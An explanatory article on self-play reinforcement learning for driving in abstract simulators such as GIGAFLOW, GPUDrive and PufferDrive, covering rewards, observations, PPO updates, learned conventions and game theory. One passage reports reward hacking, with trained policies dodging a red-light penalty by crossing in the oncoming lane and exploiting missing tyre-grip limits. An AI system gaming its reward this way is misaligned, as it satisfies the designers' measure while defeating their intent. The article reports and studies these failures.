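# Self-play reinforcement learning in large-scale abstract driving simulators

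## Self-play, conventions and simulator artefacts

Self-play reinforcement learning, best known from games such as Go and Dota, trains a program by trial and error among copies of itself. In recent years several research groups have applied it to driving. They put many simulated vehicles on a simplified map, let one neural network drive all of them, and reward each vehicle for reaching its destination without crashing. In the largest of these experiments, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used a simulator called GIGAFLOW to train a network over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any recordings of human driving. The simulators are abstract. They represent a car as a rectangle with a position and a speed, and a road as a set of points or lines, and they give the network no camera images.

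Some of what the network learns in self-play may work only with copies of itself or only in the simulator, and how much would hold among human drivers on real roads is an open question.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation learning

The thing in training is a policy: a function, here a neural network, that turns what a driver observes into an action such as steering or braking. At each time step (0.3 seconds in GIGAFLOW's training) the policy picks an action, the simulator moves the world forward, and the driver receives a reward, which is simply a number. In GIGAFLOW a driver earns 1 for reaching a waypoint and loses something for colliding, leaving the road or crossing a stop line at a red light. The policy's objective is the discounted return, a sum over all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

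G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a reward one minute (200 steps) away counts for about 82% of its full value.

Discounting can make running a red light more rewarding than waiting. Suppose a waypoint worth 1 lies just beyond a red light, and this driver's penalty for crossing the line is 0.2, so running the light yields 0.8. Waiting yields about 0.97 if the light lasts ten seconds, but only 0.67 if it lasts two minutes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights in training to ten seconds or less because of what they call the "impatient nature of discounted reward maximization". Their policy then waited at longer lights too, seemingly because it was never trained on long lights and has no memory of how long it has been waiting.

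The value estimate is a second network's prediction of the discounted return from the current situation. Training uses this prediction to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes better-than-expected actions more probable and worse ones less probable, while limiting how much a single update can change the policy.

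Imitation learning instead trains on recordings of human driving. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a network to reproduce what a human did in each recorded situation, so it learns human conventions from the data. But small errors add up, and once the cloned driver drifts off the recorded path, it meets situations that the recordings do not cover. *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) compared behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning in the same simulator. Behaviour cloning reached 25.3% of its goals and collided in 38.2% of cases, while reinforcement learning reached 71.7% and collided in 20.3%. The cloning baseline was modest, though, as its network trained for three hours on 1,000 files, while the reinforcement learning network trained for two days and about three billion steps.

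Developers of real vehicles have mostly stayed closer to imitation. In *GPUDrive*, Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) suppose that most deployed planners combine recorded data, used to predict human motion, with hand-tuned cost functions, though they cannot know because much of the software is proprietary. They grant that this approach has worked well, but think it can struggle with long-term planning and with rare, complicated encounters with people. They hope that learning by interaction will help in both situations.

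### Self-play and its moving population of partners

In self-play, copies of the policy being trained control the other road users. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the training cycle used in GPUDrive and GIGAFLOW. One shared policy chooses an action for every vehicle from that vehicle's own observations. Hundreds or thousands of traffic scenes run in parallel until the collected experience fills a buffer. PPO then updates the network, and the updated policy controls every vehicle in the next round.

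*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that the vehicles act at random and crash frequently in the first rounds. As the network improves, so does all the traffic around it. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum, because the encounters get harder without anyone designing them. Some versions of self-play also keep earlier checkpoints of the policy as partners.

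A drawback of self-play is that the other drivers are part of the training environment and change with every update. If the network picks up a habit, every car has it in the next round and can start to rely on the others having it. The cars may settle on any convention that works among themselves. This matters less in a two-player game such as Go, where one side's loss is the other's gain and neither has any reason to cooperate. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* points out that most successes of self-play come from games of that type, whereas driving is probably general-sum, since two drivers can both get through a junction or both lose. Game theory gives reasons to expect that, in such settings, a policy that does well with copies of itself is not guaranteed to do well with unfamiliar drivers.

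### Why the simulators are abstract

Trial and error is slow when most of the experience teaches nothing. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discarded about 80% of GIGAFLOW's data during training because it showed orderly driving whose outcome the value estimate had already predicted. The remaining data must include enough difficult situations, and the cars learn to handle those late in training. In one test, an obstruction closes all but one lane of a highway and every car must merge. After a hundred million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward and avoided each other, but only those on the right got past. After ten billion, cars from the far left lane sometimes got past, and after a hundred billion all of them reliably did. Some other manoeuvres took a trillion steps to learn.

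At 2,000 steps per second, which was fast in 2022, a trillion steps would take about sixteen years. GIGAFLOW completes them in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) judge photorealistic simulators such as CARLA, a widely used open-source one, too slow for reinforcement learning on this scale. Abstract simulators therefore leave out the image and give the policy a vectorised observation consisting of a list of positions, speeds, sizes and road points.

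The obvious objection is that no real car has such a list. *Pictura* (2026) argues that hardly any on-board sensor could supply this information. The argument from speed is also weaker than it was, because *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) presents a simulator that renders simple images at 50,000 vehicle steps per second on one graphics processor. Direct self-play from those images still took too much computation, but the main obstacle was now running and updating a large vision network at every step, rather than rendering.

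Nocturne (2022), an abstract driving simulator, ran on an ordinary processor. GPUDrive (2024) moved the simulation to graphics processors, GIGAFLOW (2025), built at Apple, took self-play to its largest scale, and PufferDrive (2025) rebuilt GPUDrive for faster training. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a policy needs roughly 48 hours to reach 80% of its goals in Nocturne, 1.7 hours in GPUDrive and four minutes in PufferDrive. Eugene Vinitsky is an author on all four projects, so attempts by other groups to reproduce their results are valuable. Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu, set out to reproduce GIGAFLOW's results with PufferDrive on a map of their own city.

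### What a policy can learn at one junction

At a junction without traffic lights, a car on a side road approaches a stop line while another comes along the main road. They will collide if neither changes speed. A policy that trains on this scene can learn some behaviours that are much more generally valid than others.

A policy trained by self-play can learn how far ahead to brake. A car at speed v needs at least v²/(2μg) metres to stop, where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is gravity; at 50 km/h and a friction of 0.7, that is 14 metres. This skill holds no matter who drives the other car, but it assumes that the simulated car behaves like the real one. When Sisask and colleagues moved their policies into CARLA, whose vehicles respond to the controls in a more complicated way, the policies steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress until training varied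 how strongly each car responded to steering and throttle.

A self-play policy can also learn who goes first. This is a convention, because physics doesn't determine the order and either one works as long as both drivers expect it. On human roads, the driver on the side road waits at the sign. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 variants of this encounter, some of them at roundabouts, with the same policy driving both cars. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one of the 63 scenarios, so the copies coordinate by some cue other than the sign. Their reward contained no term for yielding at a stop line, so nothing in training favoured the human rule. These runs don't test whether the side-road car would have stopped for a human who kept going.

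A policy can also learn to exploit something that exists only in the simulator. For example, a car turning from a side road into the main road at 50 km/h on a ten-metre radius needs a sideways acceleration of about twice gravity, which ordinary tyres cannot deliver. In a simulator without a grip limit, the car can make this turn without penalty and save time. Sisask and colleagues saw their early agents take sharp curves at impossible speeds and added a friction limit to stop it. The missing limit is a simulator artefact, meaning a feature of the simulated world, its reward or its traffic that has no counterpart on real roads. Rewards have such gaps too, and the same group found policies avoiding a red-light penalty by crossing the stop line in the oncoming lane. This is called reward hacking, which means collecting reward or avoiding a penalty in a way the designer did not intend.

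General driving skills, conventions between self-play partners and behaviours that exploit the simulator can all raise the return, so the training return alone cannot distinguish them. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change either the partners or the simulator while keeping everything else fixed. When a policy meets new partners in the same simulator, its braking still works, but its learned order of precedence may not. A fast turn that depends on unrealistic tyre physics fails when the simulator uses realistic tyres, even with the original partners.

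### When the partners are the artefact

The other cars are part of the simulated world, so their habits can be artefacts too. Suppose that side-road cars in training always give way, and a main-road car must decide whether to slow down as it nears the junction. At 10 metres per second, with the heaviest collision weight that GIGAFLOW uses, a crash subtracts 4 from the reward, while a waypoint adds 1. Slowing down delays the car by three seconds, or ten steps, which reduces the value of a waypoint just ahead by about 0.01. If the side-road car fails to yield with probability p, driving on loses 4p on average. The two losses are equal at p = 0.0025, ignoring the smaller reward terms and any reward the driver would have collected after the crash. So if fewer than one side-road car in 400 fails to yield, the policy does better by never slowing down.

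When other drivers always yield in training, training favours a policy that drives on, and this is correct by the standard it was trained on. The same behaviour is a bad choice around a human who fails to yield one time in fifty, and the policy will have had no practice at getting out of the way because it never met such a driver in training.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues anticipated this danger when they designed GIGAFLOW. They wanted a defensive driver whose safety does not depend on the cooperation of others, so they made some of the traffic unreliable. Up to 5% of the drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard at arbitrary moments. They also draw each driver's reward weights at random and show them only to that driver, a technique known as reward conditioning, so other drivers cannot tell from the outside whether the car ahead is cautious or reckless.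 These measures keep p in the sum above away from zero. They should teach caution towards any partner, but it is less clear that they teach which of two cars a human would expect to wait.

Random reward weights may not even be enough to make policies cautious. Sisask and colleagues used them and still list "relying too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles" among the likely reasons for their policies' failures, although they do not describe any deliberately inattentive drivers.

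### Two questions, and the evidence on them

Whether a self-play policy can drive on real roads depends on two separate questions. The first is whether the conventions it forms among its copies work among human drivers, who already have their own. The second is whether driving learned from exact observations and simplified dynamics still works with real sensors and vehicles. A policy with flawless perception could still misjudge who will wait at a junction, and one that follows human conventions perfectly could fail because its sensors lose sight of a cyclist behind a parked van. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues leave the second question open. They worked entirely in simulation, with perception largely abstracted away, and hold that claims about the physical world must wait for work on transfer.

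Theory helps only with conventions, by showing when copies of a policy can agree on something that outsiders do not share. Testing a policy among its own copies measures competence but shows almost nothing about its reliance on conventions or simulator artefacts, because the partners and the simulator stay the same. Standard benchmarks replace the partners with scripted cars or replays of recorded human traffic, and usually change the maps and vehicle dynamics too, so a poor score alone does not show which change caused it. Finding the cause requires examining the failures one at a time.

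Experiments that vary only the driving partners, or that add human data to self-play, come closest to isolating conventions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding human data. The most direct evidence about the effects of abstraction comes from policies that have to drive from camera images or in a physical car.

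## How Nocturne, GPUDrive and GIGAFLOW simulate traffic and train drivers

Nocturne, GPUDrive and GIGAFLOW all support self-play, but they differ in where the traffic comes from, what a driver observes and what earns a reward. These choices build some human driving habits into the training through the maps, goals or penalties. The policy has to learn the rest by driving among copies of itself.

### Nocturne and the driver's view

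Nocturne takes its scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large set of nine-second traffic recordings that the robotaxi company Waymo collected in several American cities. Each recording contains a map and the paths of the road users that the Waymo car's sensors detected. Nocturne puts simulated vehicles where the real ones were, replays the first second, and then lets the policy drive for 80 steps of 0.1 seconds. Each vehicle's goal is the point where the human driver ended up.

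The goals contain some information about how the humans drove. To reach one, a vehicle must come within a metre of the human's final position and roughly match the human's final speed and heading. When Vinitsky and colleagues dropped the speed requirement, the collision rate rose from 20.3% to 29.3%, even though the task should have become easier. They suggest the target speed had worked as a hint, because a car could get through some scenes just by moving steadily from its starting speed to its target speed.

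The Waymo recordings omit vehicles that the car's sensors could not detect, other vehicles flicker in and out, and the state of the traffic lights is often uncertain. Nocturne therefore keeps only vehicles that are present at the start, discards all scenes with traffic lights, and removes pedestrians and cyclists. This leaves 134,453 of 487,004 recordings, mostly of roundabouts, junctions without signals, arterial roads and parking lots. The policy drives up to 20 vehicles in a scene, and any others replay their recorded motion without reacting.

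Nocturne's main contribution is computing what a driver could see. The driver's view is a cone 120 degrees wide and 80 metres deep. The simulator sends rays from the driver into this cone, and another vehicle is visible if at least one ray reaches it without first crossing another road user. The policy's actions include turning the driver's head by up to 90 degrees to either side. From what is visible, the simulator lists the nearest 16 road users, 500 road points and four stop signs, which comes to 6,727 numbers. This model is stricter than real eyesight because the simulated world is flat, so a driver can never see over the bonnet of a parked car.

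The vehicles follow a kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and works out the car's path from its speed, steering angle and length. At small steering angles, the heading changes at a rate of about

v · tan(δ) / L

where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. The formula contains no tyre forces, so a simulated car never skids. At each step the policy picks one of six accelerations between −3 and 2 m/s² and one of 21 steering angles.

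In Nocturne, a vehicle that reaches its goal earns a reward of 80 and is removed from the simulation. A vehicle that crashes is also removed. There is no separate penalty for crashing, but the vehicle can no longer earn the 80. In their experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues add a small reward at every step, up to 0.6, for being close to the target position, speed and heading. A vehicle that stayed near the goal for all 80 steps without reaching it would earn at most 48, so reaching the goal still earns more.

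### GPUDrive's observation modes and speed

GPUDrive uses the same Waymo recordings, more than 100,000 in all, and lets the user choose among several kinds of observation. In the simplest mode, a driver observes everything within a fixed radius, including what is behind other vehicles. Kazemkhani and colleagues call this mode "somewhat unphysical" and intend it mainly for debugging. The lidar mode imitates an autonomous vehicle's laser scanner by casting rays in a full circle, 3,000 in their example. The third mode imitates human sight by confining the rays to a cone that the driver can rotate, as in Nocturne. The lidar mode is more realistic than the radius mode and also runs up to about three times faster, because the radius mode has to search through the nearby objects one after another.

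GPUDrive uses Nocturne's bicycle model by default. For imitation learning, it also offers a simpler model that ignores the vehicle's length. This model can be inverted to calculate the steering and acceleration that would have produced a recorded path. Behaviour cloning needs those actions as examples.

GPUDrive's default reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. It offers penalties for collisions, but Kazemkhani and colleagues did not use them in their experiments. A car disappears once it reaches its goal, because the recording doesn't show where it should go next. The user can also choose to end a car's run after a crash. With this reward, a crash matters only if it keeps the car from arriving. This fits Kazemkhani and colleagues' description of the trained drivers as "extremely aggressive about reaching their goals". They propose using these drivers to stress-test other policies.

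GPUDrive also does not properly represent lanes, so it cannot reward a driver for staying in one. Nothing in the reward favours the correct side of the road. If a policy trained in GPUDrive keeps to that side, it does so because the recorded starting points and destinations make it the convenient route.

GPUDrive peaks at 2.3 million steps per second, more than the million frames per second in its paper's title. The peak includes steps for every road user for which the simulator computes an observation, even parked cars. In many scenes, 25% to 75% of road users are already at or near their destination. The peak is about 200,000 steps per second if only road users that need to move are counted.

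Training is slower still, since the network has to choose actions and learn from them. Kazemkhani and colleagues give two training speeds that are hard to reconcile: 200,000 to 500,000 steps per second, and 30 million steps per hour, or about 8,300 per second. Cornelisse and colleagues compared the simulators on one consumer graphics card and reported 50,000 training steps per second for GPUDrive, 2,000 for Nocturne and 320,000 for PufferDrive. Their comparison is the better guide to how long an experiment takes, though they developed PufferDrive.

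### GIGAFLOW's roads and traffic

GIGAFLOW uses no recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues take eight maps from CARLA, with 4 to 40 km of drivable lanes each and 136 km in total, and rescale, shear and mirror them into 128 variants. Mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the policy cannot simply learn to keep right and has to use the lane directions in its observation.

Each world contains between one and 150 vehicles. The simulator draws random positions, headings and sizes, and draws again if a vehicle would be off the road or overlap another. Every driver gets a final goal and up to three waypoints, usually 20 to 200 metres apart. Because the vehicles start in random positions, they have to form orderly traffic themselves. An episode lasts up to six minutes, so a bad decision can affect a driver for much longer than in the nine-second Waymo scenes.

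Eight GPUs run 38,400 such worlds in parallel. A full training run collects a trillion transitions, each of which is one 0.3-second step of one driver. Together they amount to 9,500 years of driving and cover 1.6 billion kilometres. The average speed is therefore 19 km/h, which fits dense city traffic. At the reported price of under $5 per million kilometres, the whole run costs less than $8,000.

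GIGAFLOW's roads are much less varied than the distance driven suggests, since the cars cover each of the 136 original kilometres, in one variant or another, about 12 million times. Its variety comes mostly from the traffic. GPUDrive has more road variety, with over 100,000 short pieces of real road.

### What a GIGAFLOW driver observes and controls

A driver observes its own speed, steering angle, acceleration and size, its position in the lane, the curve of the road and the speed limit. It also observes the map at two levels of detail. The coarse level has points every 40 metres along the lanes, each with the remaining distance to the next goal. The simulator computes these distances in advance with a shortest-path algorithm, and they work much like satellite navigation. The fine level marks the edge of the road about every metre. The driver receives the nearest 80 points of each kind.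 During training, the simulator withholds a random 40% to 50% of these to save memory and imitate unreliable sensors. The map also includes nearby stop lines and traffic lights.

The driver observes the exact positions, headings, velocities and sizes of the 20 nearest other road users within 200 metres, but not their accelerations, goals or reward weights. There are no indicators, brake lights or gestures, so a driver can signal its intentions only by how it moves.

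Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not model blocked views in GIGAFLOW. They rely on showing the policy only the 20 nearest road users to get it used to incomplete information, since a busy world contains many more cars than that. But this limit leaves out distant cars, while the dangerous ones on a real street are often close by and blocked from view. In GIGAFLOW, the policy still observes a cyclist behind a parked van unless 20 other road users are nearer.

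The policy controls the car through jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. It chooses among twelve actions, which combine four values of forward jerk (−15, −4, 0 and 4 m/s³) with three of sideways jerk (−4, 0 and 4 m/s³). The simulator then updates the forward acceleration a and the speed v:

a_new = a_old + C · jerk · Δt

v_new = v_old + ½ · (a_new + a_old) · Δt

Here Δt is 0.3 seconds and C is a number close to 1 that describes how strongly each car responds. Because acceleration has to build up, a car cannot go from cruising to full braking at once. The strongest braking action takes an average car from 0 to −4.5 m/s² in one step and to the limit of −5 m/s² in the next.

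Sideways acceleration follows the same rule and determines the steering. The curvature of the path, which is 1 divided by the turning radius, equals the sideways acceleration divided by the speed squared. GIGAFLOW caps sideways acceleration at 4 m/s², so the tightest turn a car can make at 50 km/h has a radius of 48 metres. A simulator without a grip limit would allow a ten-metre radius at that speed.

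### The nine-term reward

At every step a GIGAFLOW driver receives

R = R_goal + R_collision + R_off-road + R_comfort + R_lane + R_velocity + R_reverse + R_stop-line + R_timestep

The lane term has two parts, one for direction and one for position. In the table, α is the weight of each term, v is the speed, θ is the angle between the car and its lane, and d is the distance from the driver's preferred line within the lane.

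| Term | What it adds at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 for reaching a waypoint, or the final goal at under 3 m/s | fixed |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1v) | α from 0 to 3 |
| Off-road | −α | α from 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | −α for each comfort limit the car breaks | α from 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | α · Δt · [min(cos θ, 0) + β · min(v · cos θ, 0) + 0.0025 · (1 − 2θ/π)] | α from 0.00025 to 0.025, β from 0 to 1 |
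| Lane position | −α · Δt · [d − 0.05 · e^(0.5 − d)] | α from 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Velocity | α · Δt · max(cos θ, 0) above 2.5 m/s | α fixed at 0.0025 |
| Reverse | −α · Δt while reversing | α from 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Stop line | −α for crossing the line at a red light | α from 0 to 1 |
| Time step | −α · Δt unless the car is standing still | α fixed at 0.000025 |

The goal term gives drivers a reason to drive by rewarding them for reaching goals. The distance that counts as reaching a goal varies from 2 to 12 metres between drivers, so some must follow their route precisely and others can cut corners. The collision penalty grows with speed, unlike the off-road penalty. The comfort term sets limits of 3 m/s² for forward, backward and sideways acceleration, and 5 m/s³ for jerk in either direction. Full emergency braking exceeds some of these limits, so a driver gets a small penalty for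 avoiding a crash abruptly but none for avoiding it early.

The first two parts of the lane direction term are zero while the car points roughly the right way, and become penalties when it faces oncoming traffic. The second part penalises fast wrong-way driving more than slow. The last part is a tiny bonus for being parallel to the lane. The lane position term encourages the car to stay near its preferred line, which can lie up to half a metre to either side of the centre. The distance penalty applies only while the car points within 60 degrees of the lane's direction, so it doesn't penalise a car for turning round.

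The velocity term rewards moving along the lane. At 0.00075 per step, it adds up to only 0.15 in a minute, much less than the reward for a single waypoint, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that it sped up early training and helped the cars avoid gridlock. The reverse term makes some drivers go round the block where others would make a three-point turn. The time-step term is a penalty for slow progress, which the simulator suspends while a car stands still so that waiting at a junction adds no extra penalty.

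Drivers learn some human conventions directly from this reward. They learn to follow the marked direction of traffic from the lane terms and to stop at red lights from the stop-line term. No term covers who should yield at a junction without lights, so the copies have to work out their own order.

The GIGAFLOW paper is inconsistent about stop signs. Its main text mentions penalties for "running red lights or stop signs", but its detailed definition covers only red lights. When Sisask and colleagues rebuilt the reward, they could not be sure which version GIGAFLOW had used.

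None of the nine terms in GIGAFLOW's reward penalizes speeding either, although each driver receives the speed limit as an input. *Pictura*, which otherwise follows GIGAFLOW's reward, adds a penalty for exceeding the limit by more than 2 m/s.

### How GIGAFLOW varies the partners

One network drives every car, so the traffic could easily become uniform. GIGAFLOW counters this mainly through reward conditioning, which gives every driver new random reward weights in each episode. Each driver observes its own weights, so the network learns how to drive for any set it might receive.

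The weights can change behaviour a great deal. For example, a driver whose goal lies just behind it might consider driving against traffic for ten seconds at 10 m/s. The total penalty would be about 2.75 with the heaviest direction weights, which is more than the reward for two waypoints, and about 0.0025 with the lightest. A driver with the heaviest weights will look for a place to turn, while one with the lightest may well go the wrong way if it doesn't expect to crash.

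Reward conditioning also lets an experimenter get a careful driver after training, without retraining, by fixing the weights at safe values. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses a single "careful-driver" setting for this. In their long tests, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give every car the heaviest penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights, so traffic is much tamer than in training.

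Most of the visible variety in driving may have little to do with who goes first. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random sets of reward weights, ran each in various scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark built on real driving logs, and grouped the resulting paths by similarity. The preferred position in the lane explained the most variation, followed by the goal radius, the weights for lane centring and comfort, and the two direction weights. The collision weight was not among the top six, and the analysis gives no sign that reward conditioning makes drivers treat right of way differently. However, comparing paths could have missed some differences in yielding, because a car that gives way may follow the same path a few seconds later.

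GIGAFLOW also varies the road users. Lengths range from 0.8 to 7 metres and widths from 0.8 to 3 metres, enough to cover everything from a pedestrian to a small lorry. Pedestrians are in effect tiny cars that obey the bicycle model. Top speeds range from 48 to 108 km/h, and cars respond up to 25% more or 20% less strongly to the controls than average. Each driver observes its own response factors. Sisask and colleagues vary steering and acceleration by 10% either way but hide these factors from the policy.

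Each traffic light also gets its own random timing, independent of the others at the junction. Crossing streams can therefore have green at the same time, so a policy that relies completely on green lights will have accidents. The simulator also removes 20% of single lights and 20% of whole groups, switches off all lights in 20% of episodes, and leaves 5% of the rest permanently green.

The erratic drivers make the traffic even less predictable. In a world with 150 cars, up to seven drivers are intermittently blind to other vehicles and up to 15 brake at random. These drivers get no signal that they are impaired, and they drive normally between lapses, so other drivers can't identify them in advance. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues leave the erratic drivers' trajectories out of the training data, so the network learns to survive encounters with blind drivers only from the other cars' experience.

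These lapses are random departures from the shared habits, not a rival set of habits. Suppose the copies have settled on letting the side-road car go first. An inattentive main-road driver will sometimes break this rule by accident, but no simulated driver consistently follows the human rule the way every driver on a real road would.

The network could not learn much about individual partners because it has no memory and chooses each action from the current observation alone. A car ahead that ran a red light ten seconds ago looks the same to the network as a careful driver's car with the same position and speed. Vinitsky and colleagues, and Sisask and colleagues, used networks with some memory, which could in principle pick up a partner's driving style.

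### From one observation to an update

In the earlier example of the junction without traffic lights, a GIGAFLOW car is stopped at the end of a side road, and another is approaching on the main road at 10 m/s, 30 metres away.

The simulator first assembles the side-road car's observation, and small networks turn each part of it into a list of features. The same small network processes each of the 20 neighbouring cars, and max pooling then keeps only the highest value of each feature across those cars. This makes the order of the cars irrelevant and lets an experimenter later give the policy more than 20 neighbours without retraining it. The features then pass through three layers of 1,024 units, which produce a probability for each of the twelve actions. A second network of the same design produces the value estimate. Each network has about 3 million parameters, which is small by current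 standards. The policy network selects actions for all cars in all worlds in large batches, at up to 7.4 million decisions per second.

Suppose the action sampled for the side-road car is a forward jerk of 4 m/s³. Its acceleration rises from 0 to 1.2 m/s² and its speed to 0.18 m/s, and it moves less than three centimetres. The other car travels three metres in the same step. The simulator then checks whether the centre and corners of each car are still on the road, and whether any car's corners have swept through another car. It registers collisions but does not simulate the impact. In this step no cars touch, and the reward is practically zero.

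The value estimate may change much more than that. Say it was 2.0 before the car moved and is 1.7 now, because a crash has become more likely. The surprise in this step is

δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now) = 0 + 0.999 · 1.7 − 2.0 ≈ −0.30

After 128 steps, or about 38 seconds of driving, the training program adds up such surprises for every transition. The sum is the advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse an action turned out than expected:

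A = δ₀ + (γλ) · δ₁ + (γλ)² · δ₂ + …

With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, a temporal-difference error three seconds later gets about 59% of the weight of an immediate one, and an error a minute later gets almost none. Longer-term consequences affect the policy only through the value estimate.

Next, the program discards the transitions that would contribute little to training, a step called advantage filtering. It keeps a running average of the largest advantage in recent rounds and drops every transition whose advantage has a magnitude below 1% of that average. If the average is 5, the threshold is 0.05, so the program keeps the side-road car's transition, with its advantage of −0.30, and drops those from an uneventful stretch of straight road. The filter removes most of GIGAFLOW's data, including over 90% early in training, when the share is highest. It raises the training speed from 0.53 to 1.2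 million steps per second. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had expected only a gain in speed, but the policy trained without the filter was still worse at the end of training and failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

PPO then passes over the remaining data three times. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO adjusts the network to increase the average of

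min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where "clip" holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Pulling out had a negative advantage, so the update makes it less probable, but there is nothing more to gain once the probability has fallen by a fifth.

The result depends on what the other copy does. If the main-road cars had already learned to slow down for cars from the side, pulling out would not have lowered the value estimate, and the same update could have made pulling out more likely.

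### PufferDrive and the cost of a crash

PufferDrive, the faster rebuild of GPUDrive, uses parts of GIGAFLOW's design. According to the *PufferDrive simulator guide* from Emerge Lab, the New York University group behind the simulator, version 2.0 offers both a bicycle model with direct control of acceleration and steering and a jerk model with GIGAFLOW's twelve actions. By default, the policy drives up to 32 cars in a nine-second Waymo scene, and each car observes others within 50 metres. A car receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

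The user chooses what a car does when it reaches its goal. By default, it jumps back to its starting point and continues without other traffic, so it gets more driving practice but no additional practice interacting with other drivers. It can also stop or receive a new goal. For endless driving on CARLA maps, Emerge Lab recommends placing new goals about 30 metres ahead.

PufferDrive 2.0 lacked traffic lights, overpasses and broad support for reward conditioning. Cornelisse and colleagues planned to add all three in version 3.0. Sisask and colleagues trained in PufferDrive after adding lights and reward conditioning themselves, along with the street map of Tartu and pedestrians on fixed paths. In their work on adding human data, Cornelisse and colleagues also trained in PufferDrive, but kept the plain reward of 1 and −1 so that any human-like behaviour would have to come from the data.

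Crashes are also handled differently, which affects a driver's incentive to avoid them. In PufferDrive's default settings, a crashed car continues until the episode ends. *Comfort by Construction* (2026), a study of driving comfort in the same simulator, removes cars when they crash, leave the road or reach their goal. Sisask and colleagues end a driver's run after a collision only if the driver's collision weight is at least half the maximum, reasoning that a real drive also ends with a crash. GIGAFLOW's rule is unclear, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe cars finding their way around accidents, which suggests that crashed cars stay on the road at least for a while.

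With GIGAFLOW's reward and a collision weight of 0.5, a driver that crashes at 10 m/s receives a penalty of 1.5. If the crash also removes it from the simulation with three waypoints and the final goal still ahead, it loses up to 4 more in future rewards, for a total of up to 5.5. Comparing how cautious two policies are therefore requires knowing whether crashed drivers are removed, as well as the size of the penalty.

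| | Nocturne | GPUDrive | GIGAFLOW | PufferDrive 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maps and starting positions** | Waymo recordings | Waymo recordings | 8 CARLA maps in 128 variants, random positions | Waymo recordings or CARLA maps |
| **Observation of others** | Nearest 16 in a 120-degree view, without hidden ones | Radius, lidar or human-like cone | Exact state of the nearest 20 within 200 m | Exact state of cars within 50 m |
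| **Control** | Acceleration and steering | Acceleration and steering | Jerk | Acceleration and steering, or jerk |
| **Reward** | Goal, plus closeness to it | Goal only, penalties optional | Nine terms | Goal, collision, off-road, smoothness |
| **At the goal** | Car disappears | Car disappears | Next waypoint, up to a final goal | Restart, new goal or stop |
| **After a crash** | Car disappears | User's choice | Unclear | Car continues by default |
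| **Randomises** | Choice of scene and of controlled cars | Choice of scene | Maps, traffic, goals, sizes, dynamics, reward weights, lights, driver lapses | Choice of scene, new goals in one mode |
| **Omits** | Traffic lights, pedestrians, cyclists, tyre grip | Lane network, tyre grip | Blocked views, impact physics, speeding penalty | Traffic lights, overpasses, broad reward conditioning |
| **Training steps per second** | 2,000 | 50,000 | 1.2 million on eight processors | 320,000 |

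## Theory: when copies agree on conventions that others do not share

Game theory guarantees that, in two-player games of pure competition, a fully trained self-play policy will do at least as well on average against unfamiliar opponents as against copies of itself. This guarantee does not cover driving, which is not a game of that kind.

### Why self-play is safe in a game like Go

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, because otherwise training would keep finding improvements. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain why reaching an equilibrium is enough in Go. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so one side's gain is the other's loss. At an equilibrium, the opponent's strategy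 is the best reply for the opponent and therefore the worst one for the policy, so a stranger who plays differently cannot leave the policy worse off.

It doesn't even matter which equilibrium the training finds. Suppose one training run ends with strategy A for player 1 and B for player 2, and another run ends with A′ and B′. If u is player 1's payoff, then

u(A, B) ≤ u(A, B′) ≤ u(A′, B′) ≤ u(A′, B) ≤ u(A, B)

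Changing the pairing from (A, B) to (A, B′) cannot lower player 1's payoff, because B already minimizes it against A. Changing it next to (A′, B′) cannot lower the payoff either, because A′ is a best reply to B′. The same reasoning applies to the change to (A′, B) and then back to (A, B), so all four payoffs are equal. Player 1 from the first run can therefore play against player 2 from the second without loss to either. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable.

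This argument fails at its first step in a general-sum game such as driving. Player 2 chooses B because it scores well for player 2, but it may score well for player 1 too, so replacing it with B′ can hurt both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the program picks a branch worth 3 points against best play, and a human mistake gives it 7. In the cooperative tree, it picks a branch worth 8 points with the human's help, and a human mistake leaves it with 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

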